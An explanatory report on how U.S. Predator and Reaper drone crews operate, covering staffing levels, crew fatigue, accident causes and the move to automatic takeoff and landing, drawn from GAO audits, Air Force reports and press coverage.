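# Human Crews for Predator and Reaper Drones, and What Changes When Machines Take Over Their Work

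## How a Predator or Reaper crew works

The MQ-1 Predator and the MQ-9 Reaper are armed American aircraft that fly with nobody aboard. A crew on the ground controls them over a data link, often from another continent, so the U.S. Air Force calls them remotely piloted aircraft. General Atomics built both to watch the ground for many hours at a stretch and to attack when ordered. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-1B Predator*, a fact sheet from that aircraft's years in service, lists a 55-foot wingspan, a 115-horsepower engine and two laser-guided Hellfire missiles. The Reaper weighs over four times as much empty and can carry up to eight Hellfires, according to the Air Force's January 2025 fact sheet, *MQ-9 Reaper*.

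The Air Force retired the Predator in March 2018. Thompson's *Sun setting the MQ-1 Predator* describes the last flights and the ceremony at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The Reaper still flies, but its fleet had shrunk to about 135 aircraft by mid-May 2026, less than half its size in fiscal year 2022, according to Military Times' *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest* (2026). The Air Force used those aircraft to maintain 56 combat lines, each able to keep one aircraft over a region nearly 24 hours a day. The United States has lost at least 45 Reapers in the war with Iran, according to a Washington Post count cited in Military Times' *US Air Force speeds Reaper successor timeline after Iran losses* (2026). General Atomics had already closed the production line in 2025, and the Air Force is now looking for a cheaper successor.

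### The two seats

The crew works in a ground control station, which airmen usually call the cockpit. It is a room or shelter with screens, controls and data links. The pilot, usually an officer, flies the aircraft, commands the mission and releases weapons. The sensor operator, an enlisted airman, points the cameras and holds the laser on the target. On the Reaper, one unit contains the infrared and daylight cameras and the laser, which measures range and marks targets.

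*Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how pilots and sensor operators are trained. A new pilot starts with flight training in Pueblo, Colorado, then moves to Randolph Air Force Base in Texas for instrument flying in simulators and a course on the fundamentals of remotely piloted aircraft. A sensor operator learns aircrew basics at Lackland, also in Texas, and then the sensor job at Randolph. Both go on to a Reaper training unit, most often at Holloman in New Mexico, and finish in their own squadron with a further course, which officials at two bases said takes 6 to 17 weeks. The whole route takes about a year. The Air Force at first took its drone pilots from crewed aircraft. It opened a separate career field for them in 2010, and by December 2019 people in that field made up 1,127 of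 its 1,768 drone pilots.

The standard crew is two people, but the Air Force does not always require both. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), the binding manual for Reaper crews, allows one qualified pilot to operate with the other seat empty during quiet flight above 2,000 feet. Both seats must be filled during what the Air Force calls critical phases of flight, which include taxi, takeoff and landing, any flight below 2,000 feet, the handover between launch and mission crews, any use of the laser, and every attack, from the manoeuvre towards the target until the weapon hits. A commander may assign a pilot to the second seat instead of a sensor operator, but when a live weapon needs a laser, a sensor operator must work it.

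The sensor operator also helps keep the aircraft safe. During takeoff and landing, the sensor operator watches the flight path through a different camera from the pilot's. If the approach drifts outside set limits, the sensor operator calls for the pilot to break it off and go around. In quieter phases, the sensor operator reads out warnings on the screens.

A mission intelligence coordinator often joins the pilot and sensor operator, and passes on what intelligence staff learn during the flight about threats, weather and terrain. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020) includes this coordinator in the basic crew "when required"; the 2025 sheet lists only the pilot and sensor operator. Relief crews, mechanics and analysts support them, so the work takes more people than the number of crew seats suggests.

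### One sortie, from launch to landing

Clausen's *Flying the RPA mission*, an Air Force article from the Predator era, describes a typical flight. A launch and recovery crew near the overseas runway takes off and climbs, controlling the aircraft over a direct radio link that works only within line of sight. The crew then switches on the aircraft's satellite terminal and hands control to the mission crew in the United States.

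The mission crew then spends most of its time watching. The pilot keeps the aircraft where its cameras can see the target, and the sensor operator keeps them trained on a building, a road or a person. At least once an hour, they check the fuel, oil, engine, electrical system and data link. Sorties last longer than shifts, so crews relieve each other in mid-flight. They change one seat at a time so someone is always watching the aircraft. Any strike takes place during these hours. At the end, the mission crew flies the aircraft back towards its base and returns it to the local crew, who land it.

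The Air Force calls this arrangement remote split operations. It keeps most of the people at home and lets them fly aircraft in several regions from one place. The local crew exists because of signal delay. *SLR*, Munguia's 2023 Air Force article about takeoff and landing by satellite, explains that crews use the line-of-sight link for manual landings because the satellite link lags. A communications satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a command takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach the aircraft, and the picture takes another quarter to come back. A pilot would therefore see the effect of each correction at least half a second after making it, plus the time needed to process the video. This delay hardly matters when the aircraft is circling slowly at altitude, but it matters a great deal a few feet above a runway.

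Software that takes off and lands the aircraft automatically has begun to make the local launch and recovery crew unnecessary. In Air Combat Command's fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026), a crew in the United States controls the "entire mission" by satellite, whereas the 2025 fact sheet still included a separate launch and recovery station overseas. The change is probably less complete than the newer sheet implies, since in August 2026 Air Force investigators still described a contractor, Amentum, as supplying launch and recovery crews to bases around the world.

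The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a Reaper that crashed on 31 August 2025 describes how an ordinary shift went wrong. The crew, at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota, was flying the aircraft home after it had spent about 19 hours in the air over the Middle East. The shift supervisor took over so the pilot could take a toilet break, and the engine failed while the supervisor was flying. Software tried to restart it five seconds later and again after almost six minutes, and the crew then tried twice by hand. All four attempts failed, probably because a chafed wire had shut off the fuel. By then the first pilot had returned to act as a safety observer and another colleague had come in to help with radio calls and checklists, so four people were handling the emergency in a station with two crew seats. A liaison officer told them to aim for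 a soft landing, and they put the aircraft down on open ground away from people.

The link can also fail, which crews call lost link. The aircraft should then switch to its emergency mission, a route the pilot has entered beforehand. The pilot regularly updates this route so that it avoids bad weather, high ground, threats and closed airspace from wherever the aircraft is. Crews flying low must also leave room for the turn the aircraft would make if the link failed at the worst moment.

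The emergency mission does not always bring the aircraft home. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a Predator that disappeared on 4 September 2017 describes a crew at Creech who lost video and control within a minute of sitting down. The aircraft had been flying normally at 13,000 feet. Radar controllers and a nearby fighter searched around its last position and along the preset route but made no certain sighting, and investigators found neither the wreckage nor the cause. In another Predator loss, U.S. Air Force investigators found that the link had failed in only one direction. The crew had switched control to the other console, where the throttle was at idle. When they stopped receiving data, they assumed that the aircraft was flying its emergency mission. But it was still receiving their commands, and it descended with the throttle at idle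 until it hit the ground.

### A missile strike, step by step

The search for a target often starts outside the control station. An air operations center, the headquarters that directs air missions for a regional command, decides where the aircraft goes and what kind of mission it flies, and can change both during the flight. Troops can also call for help through a joint terminal attack controller, a specialist on the ground who directs air attacks. The request follows a standard nine-item format called a nine-line. A pilot can receive one very early in a career. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For MQ-9 Crews, 2019 is Time to Reap Just Rewards*, a training commander recalls a 23-year-old pilot who received a nine-line on first sitting down in the control station and fired less than ten minutes later. At other times, the crew watches the same place for long periods to learn who comes and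 goes before anybody proposes an attack.

Next, the crew must positively identify the target on the screen, as U.S. Air Force rules require before they release a weapon. They usually have help. The sensor operator centres the camera and the pilot compares the picture with the target's description, while a ground controller may use landmarks to guide them to the spot. A separate group of imagery analysts watches the same live video from another location. In Clausen's account, which comes from a public-affairs article, these analysts can tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun, but the article gives no error rate.

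Approval to attack is a separate decision from identification, since a correctly identified enemy may be standing next to a school. Air Force rules require the crew to follow the region's rules of engagement and the operation's special instructions, which determine who may approve what. In close air support, meaning attacks near friendly troops, the ground controller normally gives the final clearance on behalf of the commander whose troops are there. Away from friendly troops, clearance usually comes from a higher commander, whose level varies by campaign. The pilot can still hold fire after receiving clearance.

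The pilot releases the missile. To prevent unintended release, the system requires both the master arm switch, which makes the weapons live, and the trigger. The pilot announces each time the master arm goes on or off, so the sensor operator knows whether the weapons are live.

The sensor operator guides a Hellfire missile by keeping the laser on the target while the missile flies. The missile steers towards the reflected light, so if the operator moves the laser in the last seconds, by accident or on purpose, the point of impact moves too. Some of the Reaper's bombs, such as the GBU-38, instead steer by satellite navigation to coordinates the crew has loaded, so the crew's part in guiding them ends before release.

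After the impact, the crew keeps the camera on the site and reports what it can see. The analysts and any controller on the ground add their own assessments of whether the weapon hit its intended target and who else was there. Video from high up provides limited evidence for this, especially where a roof has collapsed. The crew must also check its aircraft after firing, in case a weapon has failed to come off its rack.

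Five functions come out of this sequence. The assessment afterwards belongs with identifying, because it means reading the same pictures again.

| Function | Inside the station | Outside the station |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flying | Pilot | Nobody, apart from the launch and recovery crew in its own station |
| Pointing the sensors | Sensor operator | Nobody at the controls, though analysts and troops ask for particular views |
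| Identifying | Pilot and sensor operator, often with the intelligence coordinator | Imagery analysts, ground controller |
| Authorising | Pilot, who can hold fire | Ground controller, commanders |
| Releasing and guiding the weapon | Pilot releases, sensor operator guides | Whoever gives the clearance; sometimes another laser operator |

The other laser operator in the last row is a member of another aircraft's crew. Reaper crews sometimes hold the laser for a weapon that another aircraft has dropped, and another crew can do the same for a Reaper's weapon. Airmen call this buddy lasing. If a machine took over flying and pointing the sensors, three functions would remain, all of which the two people in the station already share with others.

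### Remote control, automation and autonomy

These functions already use a good deal of software, and the usual terms for it are easily confused. In remote control, a person sends inputs over the link and the vehicle carries out each one, as when a launch crew lands a Reaper by hand. In automation, software runs a fixed routine within a job that a person still holds, such as the engine restart that began five seconds after the failure in August 2025. Autonomy is a vehicle's ability to carry out a particular function without human input, so the term is of little use unless the function is named. A Reaper on its emergency mission has autonomy in flying but not in identifying or authorising.

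Writers on military machines also distinguish systems by the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. A Hellfire, for example, does not leave the aircraft until the pilot pulls the trigger. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it. Automatic landing works this way; Munguia notes that the crew supervises and can step in at once. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part after the system starts. This happens when the aircraft loses its link, because the pilot wrote the emergency route earlier and cannot change it while the connection is down. One aircraft can operate in all three ways in a single day, so the labels describe a function at a given moment better than they describe an aircraft.

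In 2014 the US Navy demonstrated patrol boats that steered themselves as a group under one supervisor. Press accounts contrasted them with the drone, which takes two people to operate. Steering corresponds to only the first of the five functions, which leaves open how much of the other four a machine would have to take over before either the pilot or the sensor operator could leave the station.

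## Staffing records: how many people one continuous patrol needs

Reaper crews work in shifts, so the Air Force assigns at least ten crews to each combat line. That means at least ten pilots and ten sensor operators to keep one aircraft overhead.

That minimum followed a 2014 GAO audit titled *Air Force*. In 2008 the Air Force had calculated an ideal number of crews for some units without including all the tasks those units performed, and its officials told GAO that the number was too low. The Air Force then operated with even fewer crews. It recognized in its guidance that too few crews weaken combat capability and harm flight safety, but it had never set a minimum. On 30 November 2015 it set one of ten crews per line, which it wrote into its manpower standard in March 2017.

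### Where a crew's week goes

A week has 168 hours, so each of ten crews spends an average of 16.8 hours in the seat, or about two eight-hour shifts. The average includes people who are on leave or on a course and fly nothing, so the others fly more. The ratio also has to cover days off, administrative duties and professional education, according to Norton's (2016) *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. Pilots in GAO's 2014 focus groups added briefings to the list. Norton also mentions an Air Force study, then unpublished, that reportedly supported the crews' view that ten was too few.

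Annual flying hours provide a rough check. Ten crews sharing every hour of the year would fly about 876 hours each. Air Force leaders said that drone pilots were flying 900 to 1,100 hours a year, against 200 to 300 for pilots of crewed aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Help for the Crispy RPA Force*. At that rate, a line would need eight to ten crews, so the Air Force was probably running its lines at or below what became the minimum. The estimate is loose because it assumes that pilots logged all those hours on combat lines. Deborah Lee James, then Secretary of the Air Force, also said that crews worked six days in a row and 13 to 14 hours a day, much longer than the time they spent flying.

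Unfilled posts add to each crew member's hours. GAO reported in its 2020 audit that in September 2019 the Air Force had 1,320 active-duty drone pilots and funding for 1,652. It had 919 sensor operators and funding for 1,277. If those shortages had been spread evenly, each ten-crew line would have had about eight pilots and seven sensor operators, and average time in the seat would have risen to 21 hours a week for pilots and 23 for sensor operators.

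The Air Force protected its combat lines by leaving more of the gaps in training units. At Holloman, its largest Reaper training unit, it had filled 75 percent of pilot instructor posts and only 58 percent of sensor operator instructor posts. These vacancies prolong the shortage, because fewer instructors train fewer new crews.

### The shortage and its reported end

The shortage persisted while the force grew. Between August 2015 and September 2019, the number of active-duty drone pilots rose from 908 to 1,320, but the Air Force added authorised posts almost as quickly, so the gap narrowed only from 22 to 20 percent. The gap for sensor operators widened from less than 10 percent in fiscal year 2016 to 28 percent. The demand came from commanders. The Air Force flew 33 combat lines in 2008 and 60 in 2015.

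Training did not keep up with departures. General Mark Welsh, then the Air Force's chief of staff, said the training system was producing about 180 people a year, though it was designed for 300, while the service was losing about 240, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pipeline Trickle and the RPA Pickle*. GAO found that the Air Force still based its calculation of how many instructors Holloman needed on a 49-day course written in 2009, although the course had grown to 83 days. In July 2019, contractors taught 53 percent of the course, active-duty instructors taught 27 percent, and nobody taught the remaining 20 percent. The Air Force responded partly by suspending about 15 percent of the training.

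Contractors were offering experienced sensor operators more than $100,000 a year, according to an Air Force document cited by GAO. The Air Force introduced extra pay and bonuses, and reenlistment among sensor operators finishing their first term rose from 42 percent in fiscal year 2017 to 64 percent by May 2019. The timing fits the incentives, though GAO did not test whether they caused the rise.

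By May 2024 Air Force officials had told GAO that they had enough drone personnel because so many were staying, and that Holloman had enough instructors given changes in the number of crews that needed training. The update contains no new headcounts to check these claims against. GAO was still monitoring the policy that the Air Force wanted the extra people for. That policy, approved in 2017 and due to take full effect in fiscal year 2024, promises squadrons "dwell", or periods away from combat to train and rest.

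Reports from 2026 suggest that the Air Force was still working towards dwell. In March it reactivated the 42nd Attack Squadron, which had been inactive since 2020. DVIDS's *Strategic Resurgence* (2026), a release from the US military's news service, says the squadron lets its parent wing follow a two-phase, six-month cycle with more advanced training and reduces the strain on older squadrons.

At ten crews each, the 56 lines that Military Times reported in 2026 would need 560 pilots and 560 sensor operators. The Air Force had far more in 2019, but not all of the extra people were spare, because the service also needs people for launch and recovery, instruction, staff jobs and dwell. Air National Guard crews also fly some of the missions.

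Drone operations can have enough aircrew and still be short of other staff. DVIDS's *25th ACMS Shifts to 24/7 Combat Support* (2026) describes a squadron of about 120 people that maintains ground control stations in Nevada. The squadron had so few qualified inspectors that a commander signed waivers allowing senior airmen to certify a station as safe for flight, a job normally reserved for higher-ranking non-commissioned officers.

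### Fatigue

For its 2020 audit, GAO held 14 focus groups with 105 pilots and sensor operators at three bases. Participants in 12 groups said it was hard to get enough sleep, and in 13 they said shift work had harmed their family or social lives. One person described an internal survey in which people on long runs of night shifts slept three or four hours and then flew combat missions for 8 to 12 hours. Aircrew must rest before flying and report any interruption to that rest, but health officials at one base said drone crews often misreport how much rest they get. Participants in one focus group agreed, and explained that when someone drops out, another person in the squadron has to do the work.

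An earlier survey for the Air Force measured sleepiness more directly. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that nearly half of the Predator crew members surveyed were sleepy enough in the daytime that their performance and safety could be expected to suffer. The researchers blamed having too few people to allow time for recovery, rather than the shift pattern itself.

Health staff at Creech, by contrast, told GAO that the shift pattern matters. They said studies favour keeping people on the same shift for three or four months so their bodies can adjust, whereas the squadrons GAO visited changed shifts every five to eight weeks. The Air Force had already adopted a plan to rotate shifts every four to six months, but GAO lists it among the plans the service had marked complete without achieving their aim. Both explanations could be right, since a tired crew could benefit from more colleagues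 and a steadier schedule.

Unit leaders recruited the focus group participants according to who was available, and GAO warns that the results do not represent all crews, even at those three bases. GAO counted the groups in which a complaint came up, so "12 of 14" does not measure how many crew members sleep badly. The sleepiness survey dates from the Predator years, before the ten-crew minimum. Neither source compares the decisions of tired and rested crews.

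There is little evidence from recent years. In EIN Presswire's *Reaper Smoke 2026 draws dozens of total and joint force RPA crews* (2026), an Air Force release, a sensor operator at a skills competition says that 24-hour operations can be very draining. This is only one person's remark, but it comes two years after officials declared the shortage over.

### The people behind the crew

Aircrew make up a small part of the total. An Air Force spokesman said each Predator or Reaper patrol needs about 170 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*, published when both aircraft were in service. The U.S. Air Force's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities* (2016) puts the total at nearly 200 people, and Clausen says there that they come from more than 30 career fields, including weather forecasting.

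Two job-by-job counts show what most of these people do. Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems* takes its Predator figures from a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists jobs that add up to 212 people, so it cannot be a breakdown of the Air Force's figure of 170.

| Job | Time | The Guardian | Mainly needed for |
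| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilots and sensor operators | Under 15% of the total | 28 | Flying and pointing the cameras |
| Maintainers | 76 | 77 | Flying, for the most part |
| Video and signals analysts | 52 | 42 | Interpreting |
| Mission coordinators | Not listed | 10 | Bringing intelligence to the crew |
| Leadership, weapons and tactics staff | Not listed | 55 | Both |

If a patrol takes 170 people in total, the maintainers and analysts counted in Time leave about 42 for everything else. At most 25 of those can be aircrew, and the rest would be coordinators, commanders and their staff. Maintenance is therefore the largest job, at around 45 percent of the total, followed by analysis at around 30 percent.

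*Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force* (2021), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts 49 people in mission control and 59 at the overseas launch and recovery site, excluding video analysts. Only six of the 59 are aircrew, three pilots and three sensor operators. Automatic takeoff and landing can eliminate those six posts, but the maintainers still have to be where the aircraft is.

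These counts may be too high for the Reaper force of 2026. They assume about four aircraft per line, but the Air Force now has about 135 Reapers for 56 lines, or fewer than two and a half per line. Fewer aircraft should need fewer maintainers, unless crews fly each one more. The analyst counts are also uncertain, because sources can differ widely. For the Global Hawk, a larger surveillance drone, Time gives 96 analysts per line, while the Air Force spokesman in Air & Space Forces Magazine gave about 160. The two probably defined the job differently or counted in different years.

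According to the Defense Science Board, the totals were large because the military added people to work around the early drones' limits. Designers had built the drones as remotely operated demonstrators, without much thought about which mental tasks a computer could take over, and the military then rushed them into war and used them in unplanned ways.

### What one crew for three aircraft would save

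If one crew always ran three aircraft, which companies and the Air Force have tried to show is possible, the 20 mission aircrew on each line would fall to about 7. That reduction of about 13 people is 8 percent of the 170 total. The ten-crew minimum dates from 2015 and the 170 from earlier, but using other totals does not change the percentage much. The reduction is about 6 percent of The Guardian's 212 and 12 percent of the 108 people in the CSIS count, which excludes analysts. Removing the six launch and recovery aircrew as well would bring the reduction to about 19 people, or 11 percent of 170.

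The Air Force could also save 13 people on each line by cutting its video analysts by a quarter or its maintainers by about a sixth. The Defense Science Board recommended automation for both groups and for the aircrew, with software to help analysts sift data and onboard monitoring to reduce repairs.

Headcount understates the value of the aircrew posts. CSIS calls operators the most expensive part of the labour and the part that most limits growth, and the shortages of 2015 to 2019 support the second claim. But it is generous to assume that one crew could always handle three aircraft. Current rules require both seats to be filled during every attack, so if two of the aircraft needed close attention at once, a second crew would have to step in. If the Air Force kept spare crews for this, it would save fewer than 13 people.

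Staffing records count posts, hours and vacancies. They do not record whether a crew identified the right person or held fire when it should have, so they cannot show whether seven people would decide as well as twenty. If the Air Force reduced the crews and kept every combat line flying, its manpower data would not show whether judgement had become worse.

### Do drones save people?

The Air Force dropped the word "unmanned" partly because it suggests that drones need fewer people than crewed aircraft. The service has said that operating an aircraft remotely takes at least as many people as operating one with a pilot on board, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lieutenant General Steven Kwast, then head of Air Force training, said that crewed aviation needs about 1.5 people per aircraft, while one drone takes about ten "at any given time", as Pawlyk reported in *Air Force Wants to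 Decrease Manning for Its UAVs* (2018).

Kwast's ten is probably the crew ratio, in which case comparing it with a crewed aircraft's 1.5 overstates the drone's relative staffing needs. The ten crews take turns at the mission controls, one at a time, to keep an aircraft overhead all week, while a crewed aircraft with 1.5 crews spends most of the week on the ground. Norton suggests treating the 20 pilots and sensor operators as equivalent to one crew on a large aircraft, such as the 14 people aboard an AC-130H gunship. Even this comparison understates the gunship's staffing needs, because its 14 people cover a single flight. Ten such crews, the number the Air Force sets for a Reaper line, would total 140 people.

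Crewed aircraft also need mechanics, commanders and planners. CSIS compared Air Force personnel costs for fiscal years 2010 to 2017 and found that they were about the same for a Reaper as for an F-22 fighter. But at its peak each Reaper flew almost 1,500 hours a year, while most crewed surveillance aircraft flew 400 to 800, so the Reaper's personnel cost per flying hour was much lower. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, helped fund the study, although the cost data came from the Air Force.

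The dispute is largely about whether to count the analysts. CSIS argues that they should not count against the drone, since a crewed aircraft carrying the same cameras for the same number of hours would produce just as much video to study. That is right when choosing between a crewed aircraft and a drone. But a count of the people a patrol needs should include the analysts, because video is of little use until someone has interpreted it. Even then, the total should not be attributed to a single user. Norton points out that one Reaper flight may go from general surveillance to guarding a convoy to supporting troops in a fight, each for a different ground commander, and that analysts pass what they find to the wider intelligence network.

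The drones probably reduced the number of people needed for each hour of surveillance, but they did not reduce the total number of people, because commanders asked for so many more hours. Predators and Reapers flew 385,000 hours in fiscal year 2017, about six times as many as all the Air Force's crewed surveillance aircraft combined. The Global Hawk also did not displace the crewed U-2, whose fleet kept flying its usual 16,000 to 17,000 hours a year from 2010 to 2017. In a 2019 audit, GAO found that the Air Force's requirement for drone pilots had risen by 76 percent in five years, while its requirement for fighter pilots had hardly changed.

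Automation has had a similar result in at least one squadron. The 11th Attack Squadron at Creech used to teach crews to take off and land the Reaper by hand. Automatic takeoff and landing made that skill unnecessary, and in October 2025 the Air Force assigned the squadron to round-the-clock combat missions. "From a manpower perspective, we got a lot bigger," its director of operations says in OShea's *11th ATKS officially becomes part of 25th ATKW* (2026).

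## Accident records: human pilots and automatic landing

Takeoff and landing are the first jobs the Air Force has moved from Reaper crews to software. In the Predator's early years, pilots landed it by hand, watching the runway through a camera with a 30-degree field of view and unable to feel the aircraft move. Accident investigators left a long record of the results. The most serious category is the Class A mishap, which involves a death or permanent total disability, the loss of the aircraft, or damage above a cost threshold that was $1 million when the early studies appeared and is now $2.5 million.

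### What brought down the early Predators

Air Force Predators had 30 Class A mishaps between fiscal years 1997 and 2006. In *Birds of Prey*, Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues (2007) compared the first 15 with the last 15, using investigation reports and a safety database that scores how much each human factor contributed. In the first group, which ran to 2003, investigators mainly blamed equipment or maintenance for nine mishaps and operators for six. In the second group, from 2004 to 2006, they mainly blamed equipment for one, maintenance for two and operators for 12.

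The mishap rates suggest that crews performed about as well in the second period as in the first. Class A mishaps fell from 23 per 100,000 flying hours to under 11. Those rates imply about 65,000 flying hours in the first period and at least 136,000 in the second, so operator error caused roughly nine mishaps per 100,000 hours in both. The rate from all other causes fell from about 14 to about two. Human error became the leading cause mainly because the machinery failed less often. The counts are small, so a modest change in how often crews made mistakes would be hard to detect.

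Every Class A landing mishap in the review happened in the last three years it covered. Typically, the aircraft bounced and damaged its landing gear and the ball that holds its cameras. Nullmeyer and colleagues point to the control delay, the narrow view and pilots who continued a poor approach when they should have gone around. The number of crews had also more than doubled, and at least half of the new sensor operators came straight from basic training. But more than two-thirds of the 30 mishaps began en route, where the aircraft spends most of its time, so even perfect landing software would have prevented less than a third of them.

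A broader Air Force study examined 221 drone accidents across the services from 1994 to 2003, including some that caused as little as $20,000 of damage. Adams (2005) reported that human factors played a part in 133 of them, or 60.2 percent. The Air Force used trained pilots, while the other services mostly used enlisted operators who were not pilots. Yet a higher proportion of Air Force accidents involved skill-based errors, mostly in following procedures. Experienced military pilots also made as many errors of judgement as the enlisted operators. This comparison is weak evidence about the value of pilot training, because the Air Force also flew larger and more complicated aircraft.

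Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, sorted military accidents by cause for the Federal Aviation Administration, which was interested in the controls and displays. Williams relied on short official summaries, safety staff and personal judgement. Human factors contributed to eight of 12 Predator accidents, and six of those eight involved a procedural error. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates*, summarise two later studies that found human factors in a smaller share of accidents.

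| Study | Accidents | Period | Human share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Williams | 12 Predator Class A | 1999–2003 | 67% |
| Air Force study described by Adams | 221, all services | 1994–2003 | 60% |
| Nullmeyer and colleagues | 30 Predator Class A | 1997–2006 | About 60%, counting only operator error as the main cause |
| Tvaryanas and Thompson, 2008 | 95 Predator accidents and near misses | 1997–2005 | 51% |
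| Giese and colleagues, 2013 | 52 Predator and Reaper Class A | 2004–2012 | 42% |

These shares do not form a trend, because the studies counted different events and defined human error differently. A 2003 Pentagon review, for example, counted Predator system failures and attributed only 16 percent of them to human error. Definitions matter because if a crew presses the wrong key when two commands look alike, one analyst may blame the crew and another the design.

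### How the controls led crews into error

Some of the errors occurred when control of the aircraft passed from one ground station or console to another. Each has its own switches and levers, and their settings take effect as soon as control passes. During one Predator handover, the crew carried out the checklist steps in the wrong order and turned off both the engine and the system that kept the aircraft stable. It dived and crashed. Williams also describes a Coast Guard test of a related aircraft, the Altair, in which the receiving station apparently had a fuel switch in the wrong position. The engine stopped, but the aircraft was high enough for the crew to restart it. The Predator that descended with its throttle at idle after a change of console had the same kind of accident.

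Keyboard commands caused other problems. The key sequence that controlled the Predator's lights was almost the same as the one that cut its engine. During one flight, a pilot accidentally started a program that erased the aircraft's onboard memory. To switch off the autopilot, a pilot had to go through four menus, which took about seven seconds on average. The main flight display did not show whether the autopilot was on.

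A crew can also misunderstand what the autopilot is doing. In June 2016, a mission crew in Nevada took over a Reaper at 8,500 feet without noticing that the autopilot's minimum altitude was set to 9,000. When the crew engaged that setting, the aircraft began to climb. According to Jaussi and Hoffmann, the pilot took the climb for a malfunction and used a command that turned off the autopilot and its stall protection. The pilot then went back to the handover checklist while the aircraft slowed with its nose too high. The sensor operator correctly said that it was stalling. The pilot added power but did not follow the stall recovery procedure, and the Reaper spiralled into the ground.

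### The dispute over automatic landing

In April 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing chief weapons buyer, criticised the Air Force for landing its Predators by hand when Army drones could land themselves. He said the Air Force had left automatic landing out of its Predator budget even though it had lost a third of the aircraft it had bought, according to Stars and Stripes' *Official*. Malenic reported in *Pentagon Raps Air Force For Omitting Auto-Landing Feature On Predator Drones* that Young estimated the feature could have prevented about a sixth of those losses.

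*No Robot in the Loop Here* (2009) noted that Young's spokesman later sent reporters slightly different numbers. The Air Force had bought 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 in Class A mishaps. The trade publication GCN reported that human error accounted for 36 percent of the losses and that 15 percent of the accidents happened during landing. Fifteen percent of 65 is about ten aircraft, and Young's estimate of a sixth is about 11. His estimate therefore holds only if automatic landing would have saved every aircraft lost on landing, with no mechanical failures on the approach and no faults in the new software.

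The Air Force's defenders answered that no automatic landing system was available for the Predator and that the one on the larger Global Hawk weighed too much, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The magazine added that the Air Force had already reduced Predator accidents by sending landing crews overseas, which removed the satellite delay. But a commander at Kandahar in Afghanistan told GCN that a Predator was very light by the end of a mission and hard to control in strong crosswinds.

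The Army's system used a small radar beside the runway to track a transponder on the aircraft. Software compared the aircraft's position with a safe glide path and sent the aircraft speed, pitch and roll commands. If a gust pushed the aircraft too far off the path, the system took it around for another attempt. AAI made the Shadow, one of the Army drones that used the system. A manager at the company said that it had flown more than 100,000 missions and caused very few landing incidents that he could remember.

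Older Army records are less favourable to automatic landing. Williams found that failures of the landing system contributed to six of 24 Shadow accidents up to April 2004, or 25 percent. The Army's Hunter drone was landed by a pilot standing beside the runway with a controller like those used for model aircraft. When the Hunter flew towards the pilot, left and right were reversed. Landing errors by these pilots contributed to seven of 32 Hunter accidents, or 22 percent. Landing problems therefore contributed to a similar share of accidents with either method. The Shadow may still have been safer per landing, but the accident counts come without the number of landings or hours flown, so the accident rates can't be compared.

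Comparing the Army with the Air Force is harder still. A Shadow weighed 330 pounds, took off from a launcher, stopped with the help of a cable and stayed within radio range. A Predator weighed up to 2,250 pounds and flew for a day at a time under satellite control. The two services trained different kinds of operators and recorded accidents differently. A Shadow cost about $325,000, so losing one did not reach the $1 million damage threshold for a Class A mishap. The Army had also classified its drones as vehicles until recently, so the rule about destroyed aircraft may not have applied to them. Young's figures are totals of lost aircraft, unadjusted for hours flown.

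Accident rates also depend on experience with the aircraft. In the five years to fiscal year 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flying hours, against 1.6 for its crewed A-10 attack aircraft. Jaussi and Hoffmann object to the comparison because the Predator fleet had flown only about 141,000 hours by then, while the A-10 had flown over four million, and accident rates usually fall as a fleet matures. Nullmeyer and colleagues report that the F-16 fighter had rates close to the Predator's at a similar stage.

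Human error persisted in the Army after landing became automatic. The Gray Eagle, a relative of the Predator that the Army first called the Sky Warrior, takes off and lands by itself. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* (Koch, 2021) attributes an average of 41 percent of the Gray Eagle's Class A to C mishaps over five years to human error. For the Shadow, the share rose from 17 percent in fiscal years 2016–2018 to 40 percent in 2019–2021. Annual flying hours fell from about 77,000 in 2017 to about 31,000 in 2021, so crews may have had less practice, though Koch mainly blames poor supervision and training.

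Many of the mistakes now happened before takeoff. One crew failed to load terrain data into the control station, and the aircraft flew into the ground. Another entered the lost-link settings incorrectly and left an antenna pointing the wrong way, and the aircraft ran out of fuel. A third launched in the wrong flight mode, so the nose dropped immediately after takeoff. A mistake in the settings can go unnoticed for hours, much longer than a misjudged landing, which the pilot usually notices within seconds.

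Planners program almost all of a Global Hawk's flight in advance, including takeoff and landing. In an earlier accident, one had landed at an alternate airport when its crew told it to taxi. They did not know that a software bug had put a taxi speed of 155 knots into the plan. The aircraft accelerated, failed to make a turn and left the runway.

### How a Reaper takes off and lands by itself

General Atomics announced the first automatic landing of an Air Force Reaper in September 2018 (Ball, 2018, *US Air Force Reaper UAS Performs First Automated Landing*). The Air Force tested the system again in October 2020, and its operational test pilots first used it on 26 February 2021 (Rio Rosado, 2021, *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test*).

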